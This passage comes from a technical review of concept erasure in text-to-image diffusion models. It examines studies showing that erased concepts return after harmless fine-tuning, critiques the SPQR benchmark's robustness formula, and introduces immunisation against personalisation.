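The object results are the most surprising. A trout resembles a truck or a car much less than one celebrity resembles another, yet training on pictures of such dissimilar objects almost completely reversed the erasure for ESD and EraseDiff. Resurgence also became more severe for ESD as the team erased more concepts at once, but they saw no such effect with the other methods.

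Some of the small increases aren't evidence of a stable edit, because later training had little erasure left to undo. Before the extra training, the SalUn models already drew the erased objects in 83.1 per cent of pictures, and UCE's models produced unsafe content in 64.9 per cent. The unsafe-content test also relies on Q16, a classifier with known errors, to keep unwanted material out of the training set, and it may have let some through.

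Suriyakumar and colleagues report a modest resurgence for MACE across all four tasks, but their figures support a resurgence only for celebrities. The object score fell, and the increases for Iron Man and unsafe content are within the reported margins of error. The Iron Man scores, which come from only five prompts, were 10.0 ± 10.0 per cent before training and 26.7 ± 16.7 per cent after.

The celebrity results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the team tested three of the methods. ESD's score rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent and UCE's from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The table is a poor basis for ranking the methods overall because each task uses a different detector. Alam and colleagues attempt an overall ranking with their SPQR benchmark.

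### A car for an airplane prompt

In the object experiments, an erased concept sometimes appeared in response to a prompt for something else, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence. In one example, they had used MACE to erase cats, trucks, automobiles, ships and birds, but not airplanes. After the erasure, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a picture of a wing on the ground. After further training on unrelated objects, the same prompt produced a car.

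They counted how often this happened across 2,000 prompts for objects they had not erased, excluding mistakes the model had already made before the extra training. MACE's rate was 0.30 per cent with three erased objects and 0.40 per cent with five, or about six and eight prompts. SDD had the highest rate, at 0.77 per cent. UCE, which barely changed in the direct tests, reached 0.37 per cent with three erased objects. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no cases.

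Rates this low are hard to interpret without a count for the original model. Airplane pictures often show an airport, where a car or service vehicle may be in the background, so the original model may draw one at a similar rate. For MACE with three objects, the margin of error is also as large as the rate. The example therefore shows that an erased object can appear for an unrelated prompt, but the count doesn't show that this is more common after erasure and fine-tuning than in the original model.

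### Training on neighbouring subjects

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) independently found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return, even after training with general or unrelated prompts. They erased one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on ten other subjects in turn. When the erased concept was golf balls, the subjects ranged from golf clubs and driving ranges to yoga mats and piano keyboards.

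Training pictures can accidentally show the erased concept, as when a picture of a golf club includes a golf ball. According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the team instructed the model that generated the training pictures to leave out the erased concept, then used a classifier to remove pictures that still showed it. The experiment therefore tests whether fine-tuning brings back a concept without examples of it, apart from any the classifier missed.

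The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after training on all ten subjects.

| Erased concept | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 1 → 11 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 4 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 0 → 5 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 22 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 → 39 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 24 | not reported |
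| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 24 | 4 → 33 | not reported |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | 31 → 53 | not reported | 0 → 13 |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | not reported | 16 → 70 | 0 → 61 |

The ESD results agree with those of Suriyakumar and colleagues, but UCE looks less stable in this study. Its score for Brad Pitt rose by 20 points, whereas its average for 100 celebrities in theirs stayed below half a per cent. The two teams used different training pictures and amounts of training, so a method that is stable on one set of celebrities may not be stable on another.

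Receler resisted the return of golf balls well, but its nudity score rose from 0 to 61 per cent and had already reached 53 per cent after fine-tuning on the first four subjects. The supplement doesn't list the subjects used in the nudity test. If they included swimwear or figure drawing, for example, the training pictures may have supplied part of the concept without triggering the classifier. The Van Gogh test has the same problem, because its subjects included Impressionism and Neo-Impressionism, which have much in common with his painting. Golf balls and dogs give clearer evidence because a picture either contains one or does not.

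George and colleagues also propose measuring stability by the revival point, the number of subjects a model can train on before an erased concept counts as restored. To count as restored, the concept must have a classifier score of at least 30 per cent and a CLIP score within 0.02 of the original model's. The CLIP requirement can exclude serious cases. Receler and MACE produced nudity in most test pictures, far exceeding the classifier threshold, but their CLIP scores of 0.28 and 0.23 fell short of the required 0.30. Neither therefore has a revival point, and a developer who relied on this measure would overlook the nudity they produced.

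### What the overlap theory proves

Training on one prompt changes a model's response to others because they share weights. Suppose that a training prompt feeds the vector $c$ into a matrix $W$. One step of ordinary gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta\,g\,c^T$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. The output for an erased name with vector $c_e$ then shifts by

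$$\Delta W\,c_e=-\eta\,g\,(c^Tc_e).$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, training on one doesn't affect the other. The vectors for two celebrities' names probably overlap, so training on one name affects the other. The direction of the shift depends on $g$, so it doesn't necessarily lead back towards the old output.

Suriyakumar and colleagues build their explanation of resurgence on this kind of overlap. They analyse a simplified diffusion model in which a single matrix does all the work. It receives $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, a picture $x_0$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$, and predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, and $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector or matrix that lies in those directions. They define successful erasure as $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$ and then derive a lower limit for the gradient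 that fine-tuning produces inside $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L\rVert_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$, the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. For a training step of the best possible length, a further bound divides the right-hand side by $\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new pictures inside $\mathcal{C}$. Such a step moves the weights further in the concept's directions when the new pictures vary less in those directions. The team concludes that some resurgence is inevitable in this model whenever the overlap isn't zero.

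The bound is weaker than it looks because $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$. This eigenvalue is zero if $\mathcal{S}$ contains any direction orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$, however much the other directions overlap, and the bound then requires only that the gradient be no smaller than zero. A direct calculation shows that when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$, the gradient inside $\mathcal{C}$ is exactly $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$, which is nonzero whenever there is noise to predict. The weights inside $\mathcal{C}$ therefore change, but they would change even if the new pictures had no overlap with the concept.

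A change in these weights is also not the same as a return of the concept. Take one direction inside $\mathcal{C}$ and let $v$ be the variance of the training pictures in that direction. The weight that predicts the noise best is

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha v+(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $1-\alpha$ is 0.25 and the original training pictures had $v=1$, the original weight $w$ is 0.5. Erasure sets it to 0, and further training on pictures that contain nothing in this direction ($v=0$) raises it to 2. The model's estimate of the clean picture in this direction is $(1-0.5w)\,x_t/\sqrt{0.75}$. With the original weight, this keeps about 87 per cent of $x_t$. With a weight of 2 it keeps nothing, so the model removes the concept as if it were noise.

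The proof assumes that $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$, meaning that erasure leaves nothing of the concept in the matrix, so anything that appears there later must come from the new data. In the celebrity experiment, however, faces returned that were not in the new data. The proof therefore shows that fine-tuning disturbs the erased directions of a linear model, but it doesn't explain how a real model recovers a particular face. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models.

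The results fit better with the view of Lu and colleagues that most edits steer the model away from a concept it can still draw. Later training would then only have to weaken the steering. Research on image classifiers is consistent with this. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to around 50 per cent. Further training on the remaining data alone could restore it to nearly 100 per cent. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes the apparent success of many unlearning methods mainly to a mismatch between a network's last-layer features and the classifier that uses them. Image generators have no such final classifier, so this is only a parallel.

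Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps a name directly to a general term such as "a person" and limits the edit to cross-attention. MACE instead redirects the surrounding words and relies partly on fine-tuning, which later fine-tuning may undo. To check that UCE's low scores weren't a result of training the wrong layers, the researchers tried retraining all the weights and retraining only cross-attention. In both cases, the erased celebrities appeared in at most 0.4 per cent of pictures on average. This shows that the edit withstood that training but doesn't identify the reason. The 20-point rise for Brad Pitt in the other study suggests that a direct mapping isn't always enough.

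### Teaching an erased concept again

In the first version of their paper, Liu and Zhang directly targeted the erased concept when they trained models that had been edited with UCE and ESD. They used DreamBooth with a small set of pictures of the concept, and separately a reversed form of ESD, which strengthens the model's response to the concept's name instead of weakening it. A little training was often enough to bring a concept back, so they conclude that the edits only suppress it.

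DreamBooth results alone can't support that conclusion, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models subjects they have never seen. Reversed ESD needs no pictures of the concept, but its formula appears to take the training target from the original model, which would supply the concept just as pictures do. Liu and Zhang stress that they chose simple procedures to serve as diagnostic tools, not to build the strongest attack. They also note a possible paradox, that as personalisation methods improve, they can reverse an erasure more easily. This holds whether or not the edit destroyed the original concept.

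*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tracked, step by step, how erased concepts return during fine-tuning. It introduces CeFlune, an erasure method that fine-tunes only the linear layers that respond differently to the concept's name and to an empty prompt. The team erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CeFlune and five other methods. They then froze each erased model and trained an adapter for it on 2,000 pictures in his style that the original model had generated. They measured the erasure rate, which is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier does not detect the style.

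CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99 per cent to 6.5 after 50 training steps and to 0 after 100. ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent. UCE and SPM were already weak at erasing Van Gogh, with rates of only 43.5 and 53.5 per cent in the study's main test. AdvUnlearn kept most of its erasure, falling from 92 per cent to 72.5 after 100 steps.

AdvUnlearn, like Receler, relies on adversarial training, which takes a lot of computing time. In the same study, erasing parachutes took 53 hours with AdvUnlearn and 36 minutes with CeFlune. But resistance to adversarial inputs doesn't seem to explain the slower re-teaching. CeFlune was among the easiest models to retrain, yet five attacks that searched for prompts, images or starting noise had their lowest average success rate against it, 23.7 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent against AdvUnlearn.

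The location of AdvUnlearn's edit may matter more. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* lists six changed linear layers with 7.09 million parameters. One block of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has four layers of 768 by 768 weights and two of 768 by 3,072, which total 7.08 million, plus a few thousand other parameters. The match suggests that AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder. The team trained all the adapters in the denoiser, where they can't repair the text encoder and can only learn a new response to its output for "Van Gogh". That output may be similar to the encoder's output for other words. If so, the 72.5 per cent reflects where the team placed the adapter as much as how thoroughly AdvUnlearn removed the style.

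The experiment also has no comparison with a model that never knew the style. Suppose a model needs $n_{erased}$ steps to reach a given rate of Van Gogh pictures after erasure, and a model that never saw his work needs $n_{never}$. The share of the training that the erased model saves is

$$1-\frac{n_{erased}}{n_{never}}.$$

Suppose an erased model needs 50 fine-tuning steps to produce the concept again. If a model that never learned the concept needs 500, the erased model needs 90 per cent fewer steps, and much of its ability probably survived the edit. If the other model needs only 60, the difference is 17 per cent, and most of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. Either result is plausible with 2,000 training pictures.

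The CeFlune team suggests that easy restoration may also be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes, for example if an artist's estate later grants a licence, and wants future methods to allow for such changes. A developer who has kept the original weights could go back to them, so easy restoration helps most when the erased model has since had other training that would be costly to repeat. But anyone else who has the erased model's weights can restore the concept just as easily, with or without a licence. Developers who release their weights usually want to prevent this, and some researchers now train models to resist later personalisation.

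Resurgence requires neither pictures of the concept nor an intention to restore it, as re-teaching does, so it is harder to say who is responsible. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer has to remove a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to a user who restores it by accident. A user who trains a supposedly safe model on harmless pictures has no obvious reason to test it again for concepts its developer already removed.

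## SPQR: ranking safety methods after harmless fine-tuning

Alam and colleagues use the term "unintentional attacker" for a user who weakens a model's safety by training it on harmless pictures. The term also covers companies that fine-tune models for customers. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) had already warned that people who personalise a model for harmless purposes often don't know about this risk, and that controls on a commercial fine-tuning service don't remove it. Alam and colleagues built a benchmark for the problem, SPQR, which they released in November 2025 and later revised. It ranks safety methods by how well a model works after erasure and how much of its safety survives further training.

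The main test covers eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most appeared in earlier experiments, including Scissorhands, which Suriyakumar and colleagues called SHS in their resurgence tests. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) is new here. The team trained each erased model on COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. They chose the training pictures regardless of what the developer had erased, whereas George and colleagues had picked subjects close to the erased concept.

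### Four scores and one total

Harmfulness, $h$, runs from 0 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of pictures that the classifiers flag when the model receives harmful prompts. The safety score is $S=1-h/100$, measured before the extra training. Prompt adherence, $P$, is the CLIP similarity between pictures and harmless prompts, divided by the score of an unedited Stable Diffusion 3. Quality, $Q$, comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is lower for better pictures. Robustness, $R$, depends on how much harmfulness changes during the extra training. The total is the harmonic mean of the four:

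$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1R}$$

For RECE, this gives

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.938}+\frac{1}{0.973}+\frac{1}{0.934}+\frac{1}{0.980}}=\frac{4}{4.185}=0.956.$$

SPQR combines four scores using a harmonic mean, which prevents a method from making up for one very low score with three good ones. AdvUnlearn scores 0.894, 0.953, 0.780 and, for robustness, 0.159. The reciprocals of these scores add up to 9.739, of which robustness alone contributes 6.289. Dividing four by that sum gives an overall score of 0.411, whereas an ordinary average would have given 0.697.

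The table shows the results after the team had trained all the denoiser's weights on COCO.

| Method | Safety | Prompt adherence | Quality | Robustness | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.684 | 0.865 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 |
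| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.477 | 0.575 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 |
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.149 | 0.392 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.726 | 0.166 |

The paper's text gives RECE's total in this setting as 0.608 instead of 0.956. A prompt score of about 0.29, typical of a raw CLIP similarity, would produce a total of 0.608, so that figure is probably left over from a version that didn't divide by Stable Diffusion 3's score.

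EraseDiff ranks last because of its quality score, which is partly set by convention. It has the worst FID in the group, and the quality formula gives the worst FID a small constant instead of zero so that the harmonic mean isn't zero. The table implies a constant of 0.05, although the paper gives 0.001 as an example. With 0.001, EraseDiff's total would be about 0.004.

### What the robustness score measures

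The paper defines robustness as

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}},\qquad \Delta_h=h_{after}-h_{before}.$$

If harmfulness doesn't change, this formula gives 0.5, so RECE's 0.980 would mean that further training had made the model safer. Solving for the change gives $\Delta_h=\ln\frac{1-R}{R}$. On the 0 to 100 scale of the safety score, RECE's harmfulness would have fallen by 3.9 points, from 6.2 to 2.3. AdvUnlearn's 0.159 would mean a rise of only 1.7 points, from 10.6 to 12.3, which hardly fits the collapse that Alam and colleagues describe. A scale from 0 to 1 can't produce either score, because $R$ could then only lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

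Other rows show that this formula can't have produced the table. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 means its harmfulness started at 0.2. For the formula to give its robustness of 0.726, harmfulness would have to fall by about 1.0 points, to below zero.

A different formula fits much better:

$$R=e^{-\Delta_h/10}$$

With the exponential formula, a model with no change scores 1. The evidence for this formula is the spacing of the scores. All eleven safety scores are multiples of 0.002, as they would be if the team had tested each model on 500 pictures and each flagged picture lowered the score by 0.002. Changes in harmfulness should then be multiples of 0.2 points. The changes calculated from the eleven robustness scores fit this pattern almost exactly with the exponential formula, but not with the formula in the paper. The exponential formula gives changes of 0.2 points for RECE, 0.6 for UCE,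 3.2 for SalUn and 18.4 for AdvUnlearn.

Alam and colleagues don't publish the rates before and after training, even in the supplement. The next table gives reconstructed rates, assuming the exponential formula is right.

| Method | Flagged before training (%) | Implied rise (points) | Implied rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
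| RECE | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| ESD | 6.4 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| SPM | 8.0 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 18.4 | 29.0 |
| FMN | 11.6 | 19.0 | 30.6 |

On these figures, RECE changed least, by one picture in 500, but it didn't end up safest. SalUn, EraseDiff and MACE began with so few unsafe pictures that they still produced fewer than RECE after fine-tuning, even though it weakened them more. Robustness measures how much a method changes, so one that starts out moderately unsafe and stays that way scores well. A developer who mainly wants few unsafe pictures after fine-tuning might prefer MACE to RECE, despite MACE's lower total.

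RECE and UCE differ in robustness by only two pictures in 500. For a rate near 6 per cent, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way, or ten pictures, and the tables show no margins of error. The order of these two methods is therefore uncertain, but the fall of AdvUnlearn and FMN is far too large to be chance.

The robustness scores fall in the same order whichever formula is right, since both give a lower score to a larger rise, but the totals differ. If the team had put the reconstructed changes into the printed formula as fractions, RECE's robustness would be 0.4995 and AdvUnlearn's 0.454, and their totals would be 0.77 and 0.71 instead of 0.956 and 0.411. Alam and colleagues tried nine variations of the scoring, including different weights and a rescaled exponent, and the top three methods stayed the same each time, which supports the order near the top but not the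 size of the gaps.

The ranking also doesn't hold for other routes. RECE ranks first here, but learned tokens defeated it in the tests by Lu and colleagues. STEREO resisted those tokens well but ranks seventh here.

### How much of the rise is lost safety

A model may become more harmful during fine-tuning even if it has no safety edit to undo. *No Safe Dose* (2026) provides a comparison that SPQR lacks, using seven models trained on datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures. It then fine-tuned each model on a curated set of attractive pictures that none of four safety classifiers had flagged. The unsafe rate rose in all seven models, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. For the model whose original training set had no unsafe pictures, the rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

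Seven of SPQR's eleven methods have an implied rise of 4.2 points or less, near the bottom of that range or below it. Scissorhands and STEREO fall within the range, and only AdvUnlearn and FMN clearly exceed it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and classifiers. *No Safe Dose* also trained much longer, with more than 1,500 passes through about 3,000 pictures, compared with 10 to 20 passes in SPQR's full fine-tuning. To settle the question, Alam and colleagues would need to train the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same way as the erased models.

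The usual checks on a fine-tuned model, image quality (FID) and adherence to prompts (CLIP similarity), would not reveal a rise in harmfulness. After training on COCO, FID improved for all eleven methods and CLIP similarity improved or stayed level. AdvUnlearn's FID improved by 57.4 and its CLIP similarity by 0.026, but its harmfulness rose more than that of any other method except FMN.

Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning repairing damage done by the safety methods. EraseDiff had damaged its model most, and its FID improved most, by 216.8. RECE and MACE had done little damage, and their FID improved by 1.4 and 0.8. Better image quality may also make unsafe content more recognisable, so the repair could account for some of the rise in flagged pictures. It can't account for all of it, because STEREO's FID improved by only 14.8 and its implied rise in harmfulness was three times EraseDiff's.

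CLIP similarity and FID can also miss losses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises both as too coarse to detect fine-grained damage to meaning. A model that scores high for prompt adherence may therefore still draw the right objects in, for example, the wrong colours or positions.

To measure harmfulness, Alam and colleagues replaced Q16, the classifier Suriyakumar and colleagues had used, with a combination of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard because of doubts about Q16's reliability. In the comparison with human labels described earlier, the combination missed 11 per cent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones. Its average F1 score was 0.87, ranging from 0.82 for violence to 0.90 for brutality.

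Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own pictures. If the classifiers wrongly flagged a tenth of all safe pictures, even a perfectly safe model would score about 0.90 for safety, but five of the eleven methods score 0.98 or more. The pictures that people labelled probably included more borderline cases than an erased model generates. The human check shows that the classifiers agree fairly well with people on difficult pictures, but it can't be used to correct the published scores.

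Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that UCE and MACE changed little in their test of unsafe content. But EraseDiff lost most of its safety in that test, while in SPQR it is tied with SalUn for third place in robustness. The choice of classifier and prompts may explain some disagreements between studies.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Alam and colleagues repeated the COCO test with two lighter kinds of training, one updating only the cross-attention layers and the other only a LoRA adapter. The table gives the robustness scores for all three kinds of training.

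| Method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |
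| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

Six methods score above 0.9 with an adapter. STEREO improves most over full fine-tuning, from 0.383 to 0.923, which implies a rise of 0.8 points instead of 9.6. But UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn do worse with an adapter than with full fine-tuning, and FMN does badly with all three kinds of training. A developer therefore can't assume that an erased model is safe to personalise just because the user trains only a small file.

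Alam and colleagues attribute the better results to the adapter's limited size. Its updates stay in a small part of the space of possible weights, so they are less likely to disturb a safety edit. The amount of training is another possible reason, since the adapters had one to three passes through the data, compared with three to eight for cross-attention training and 10 to 20 for full fine-tuning. The effects of size and training can't be separated using the table.

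Another experiment isolates the effect of size more clearly by varying the adapter's rank. As the rank rose from 4 to 8 to 16, UCE's robustness fell from 0.923 to 0.819 to 0.671, and SPM's from 0.742 to 0.571 to 0.398. ESD's fell less, from 0.981 to 0.942 to 0.867. (Its score at rank 8 differs slightly from the 0.950 in the main comparison, which used the same rank.) The rank-16 adapter damaged UCE's edit more than training every weight of the denoiser did. The pattern across ranks was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger model of the same family.

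Alam and colleagues count UCE among the methods that withstand adapters because their safety is spread through the network. That fits neither UCE's scores nor its design, since it edits only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which the adapters also act on. Training that can change every weight may spread what it learns over many layers, while training limited to a few kinds of matrix has to put more of the change where UCE's edit is. This would explain UCE's lower scores in both lighter tests, but RECE edits the same matrices and its scores hardly changed.

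AdvUnlearn's last place is also unexpected. It was the most stable of six methods when the CeFlune team retrained erased models on Van Gogh's style. The adapters in that test were in the denoiser, while AdvUnlearn's edit appears to be in the text encoder. According to the main text of *SPQR*, its adapters also cover the text encoder, where they could undo such an edit, but the supplement mentions only the denoiser. Even if the adapters cover the encoder, this wouldn't explain the full fine-tuning result, because that training left the encoder unchanged and AdvUnlearn still scored only 0.159.

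In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also compared fine-tuning methods. They used UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to balance the share of men and women in pictures of six professions, then fine-tuned the model on other pictures. The gender share moved by an average of 0.115 with each of full fine-tuning, LoRA on the text encoder, and DoRA (a variant of LoRA), and by 0.057 with DreamBooth. They recommend LoRA or DreamBooth to users who want to keep an edit, but these averages support only DreamBooth.

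Even the larger shift, 0.115, may be due to chance. He and colleagues generated 30 pictures per profession. If a model draws men and women equally often, two independent sets of 30 pictures will differ by about 0.10 on average. The observed shift is hardly larger, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of training is gentler.

### Other languages, art styles and medical scans

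COCO is close to what Stable Diffusion can already generate. Companies often fine-tune a model to add something it lacks, so Alam and colleagues also trained the erased models on other data. They used COCO captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, with about 5,000 examples per language. They also used specialist data: about 5,000 pictures in styles such as cartoon, ink and oil painting, and about 5,000 medical images. In all of these tests, they trained all the denoiser weights. The table shows robustness for seven of the methods.

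| Method | General | Arabic | Spanish | French | Hindi | Art styles | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.605 | 0.786 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.506 | 0.677 | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.742 | 0.951 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.726 | 0.432 | 0.801 | 0.941 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.227 | 0.398 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.979 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.606 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
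| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.275 | 0.449 | 0.360 | 0.278 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.319 | 0.045 | 0.294 | 0.289 |

Translated captions damaged RECE, UCE and ESD much more than English ones did, although both described the same kind of everyday scene. Across all eleven methods, the average was 0.39 for Arabic and 0.37 for Hindi, compared with 0.51 for Spanish and 0.54 for French. One plausible reason is that the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned mostly from English. If it represents Arabic and Hindi poorly, the denoiser has to change more to use the captions.

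MACE is the exception, with an average of 0.756 over the four languages. This is above its own score for English and slightly above RECE's 0.740. Alam and colleagues suggest that MACE's training gives it safety signals that don't depend on language, but they didn't test this. The scores also vary widely within a single method. FMN reached 0.710 with Spanish and 0.042 with Hindi. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this difference is due to the language.

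Medical images did little damage to most of the methods, perhaps because brain scans and chest X-rays have so little in common with the scenes that harmful prompts describe, but art styles did more. The benchmark averages the two into one score for specialist data, which makes RECE and UCE look safer for artistic work than they are. RECE, UCE, ESD and SPM all have a lower average with specialist data than with COCO, contrary to the supplement's general statement that specialist data is less damaging. SalUn ranks first with specialist data, at 0.872, instead of RECE.

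The choice of harmful prompts affects the scores as much as the training data does. The scores so far match those for a single set of test prompts, ViSU. On Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, ESD's robustness fell from 0.684 to 0.020 after training on COCO, and UCE's fell from 0.942 to 0.384. RECE scored 0.727 and MACE 0.726. So a model that seems stable with ordinary harmful prompts may have become much easier to manipulate deliberately.

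### Other base models and repeated erasure

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safety on newer base models, though SPQR tested only a few methods on them. After full fine-tuning on general data, UCE's robustness was 0.861 on SDXL, 0.850 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.910 on FLUX, while ESD's was 0.603, 0.559 and 0.682. The gap between the two methods is about the same on the two transformer models as on SDXL, which uses the older U-Net design. SPQR reports RECE results only for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so RECE's first place is unconfirmed on newer models.

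Results on newer models also depend on how a team adapts the method. Alam et al. report a prompt adherence of 0.994 and a quality of 0.931 for UCE on SDXL. He et al. tried the same combination but left it out of their comparison because some of the pictures came out grey and noisy.

One possible remedy is to erase the concept again after each round of fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues tried this with three methods and report that it restored 86 per cent of the original safety level for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for FMN. The RECE figure is puzzling, because a robustness of 0.980 means there was almost nothing to restore. The 86 per cent could be a share of the safety lost, which was very small, or of the original safety score, in which case the second erasure left the model less safe than it was after fine-tuning.

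A company that fine-tunes models for customers can repeat the erasure and test the result before delivery. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home is unlikely to do either, so the protection in openly released models has to survive fine-tuning. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* also found that leading methods largely fail after training on harmless data, and it proposes preparing the model in advance.

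## Training a model to resist later personalisation

Before releasing a model, a developer can simulate the training that users would do to personalise it, and adjust the weights so that this training works poorly for chosen concepts. Zheng and Yeh (2023) call this immunisation in *IMMA*. Earlier tools such as Glaze and MIST require artists to alter their pictures before publishing them so that personalisation fails. With immunisation, the developer does the work instead and needs pictures of every concept to be blocked.

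### The two-level objective

IMMA trains a model against a simulated user. Let $\theta$ be the weights that the developer will release and $\phi$ whatever the user trains. With textual inversion, $\phi$ is the vector of one token. With LoRA it is the adapter's thin matrices, and with DreamBooth it is some or all of the model's own weights. IMMA looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\;L(x_I;\theta,\phi^*)\quad\text{where}\quad\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\,L(x_A;\theta,\phi).$$

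Here $L$ is the squared error that the personalisation technique normally minimises. On the right, the simulated user personalises the model with pictures $x_A$ of the blocked concept. On the left, the developer changes $\theta$ to make the personalised model's error as large as possible on other pictures of the same concept, $x_I$.

Zheng and Yeh let the simulated user take one training step, then change the weights a little, and let the user continue from there, because running the user's training to the end after every change would take far too long. They change only the cross-attention layers. When they left out the simulated user and simply raised the model's error on the blocked concept, the damage spread to other concepts. For example, after they had treated a model against a wooden pot, DreamBooth produced poor pictures of a purse.

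A model with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates what the rehearsal can achieve. Suppose the user's token is one number $\phi$ and the error is $(\theta\phi-1)^2$. The user starts at $\phi=0$ and takes gradient steps of size 0.1, each of which multiplies the remaining gap, $1-\theta\phi$, by $1-0.2\,\theta^2$. If $\theta=2$, the factor is 0.2, and one step reduces the error to 0.04. If the developer has lowered $\theta$ to 0.5, the factor is 0.95, so the error is still 0.90 after one step and the user needs 32 steps to reach 0.04.

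The developer has slowed the learning, but $\phi=2$ still gives a perfect fit. Only $\theta=0$ rules out every solution, but the weight then passes on nothing from any token, including tokens for permitted subjects.

### IMMA's results for each technique

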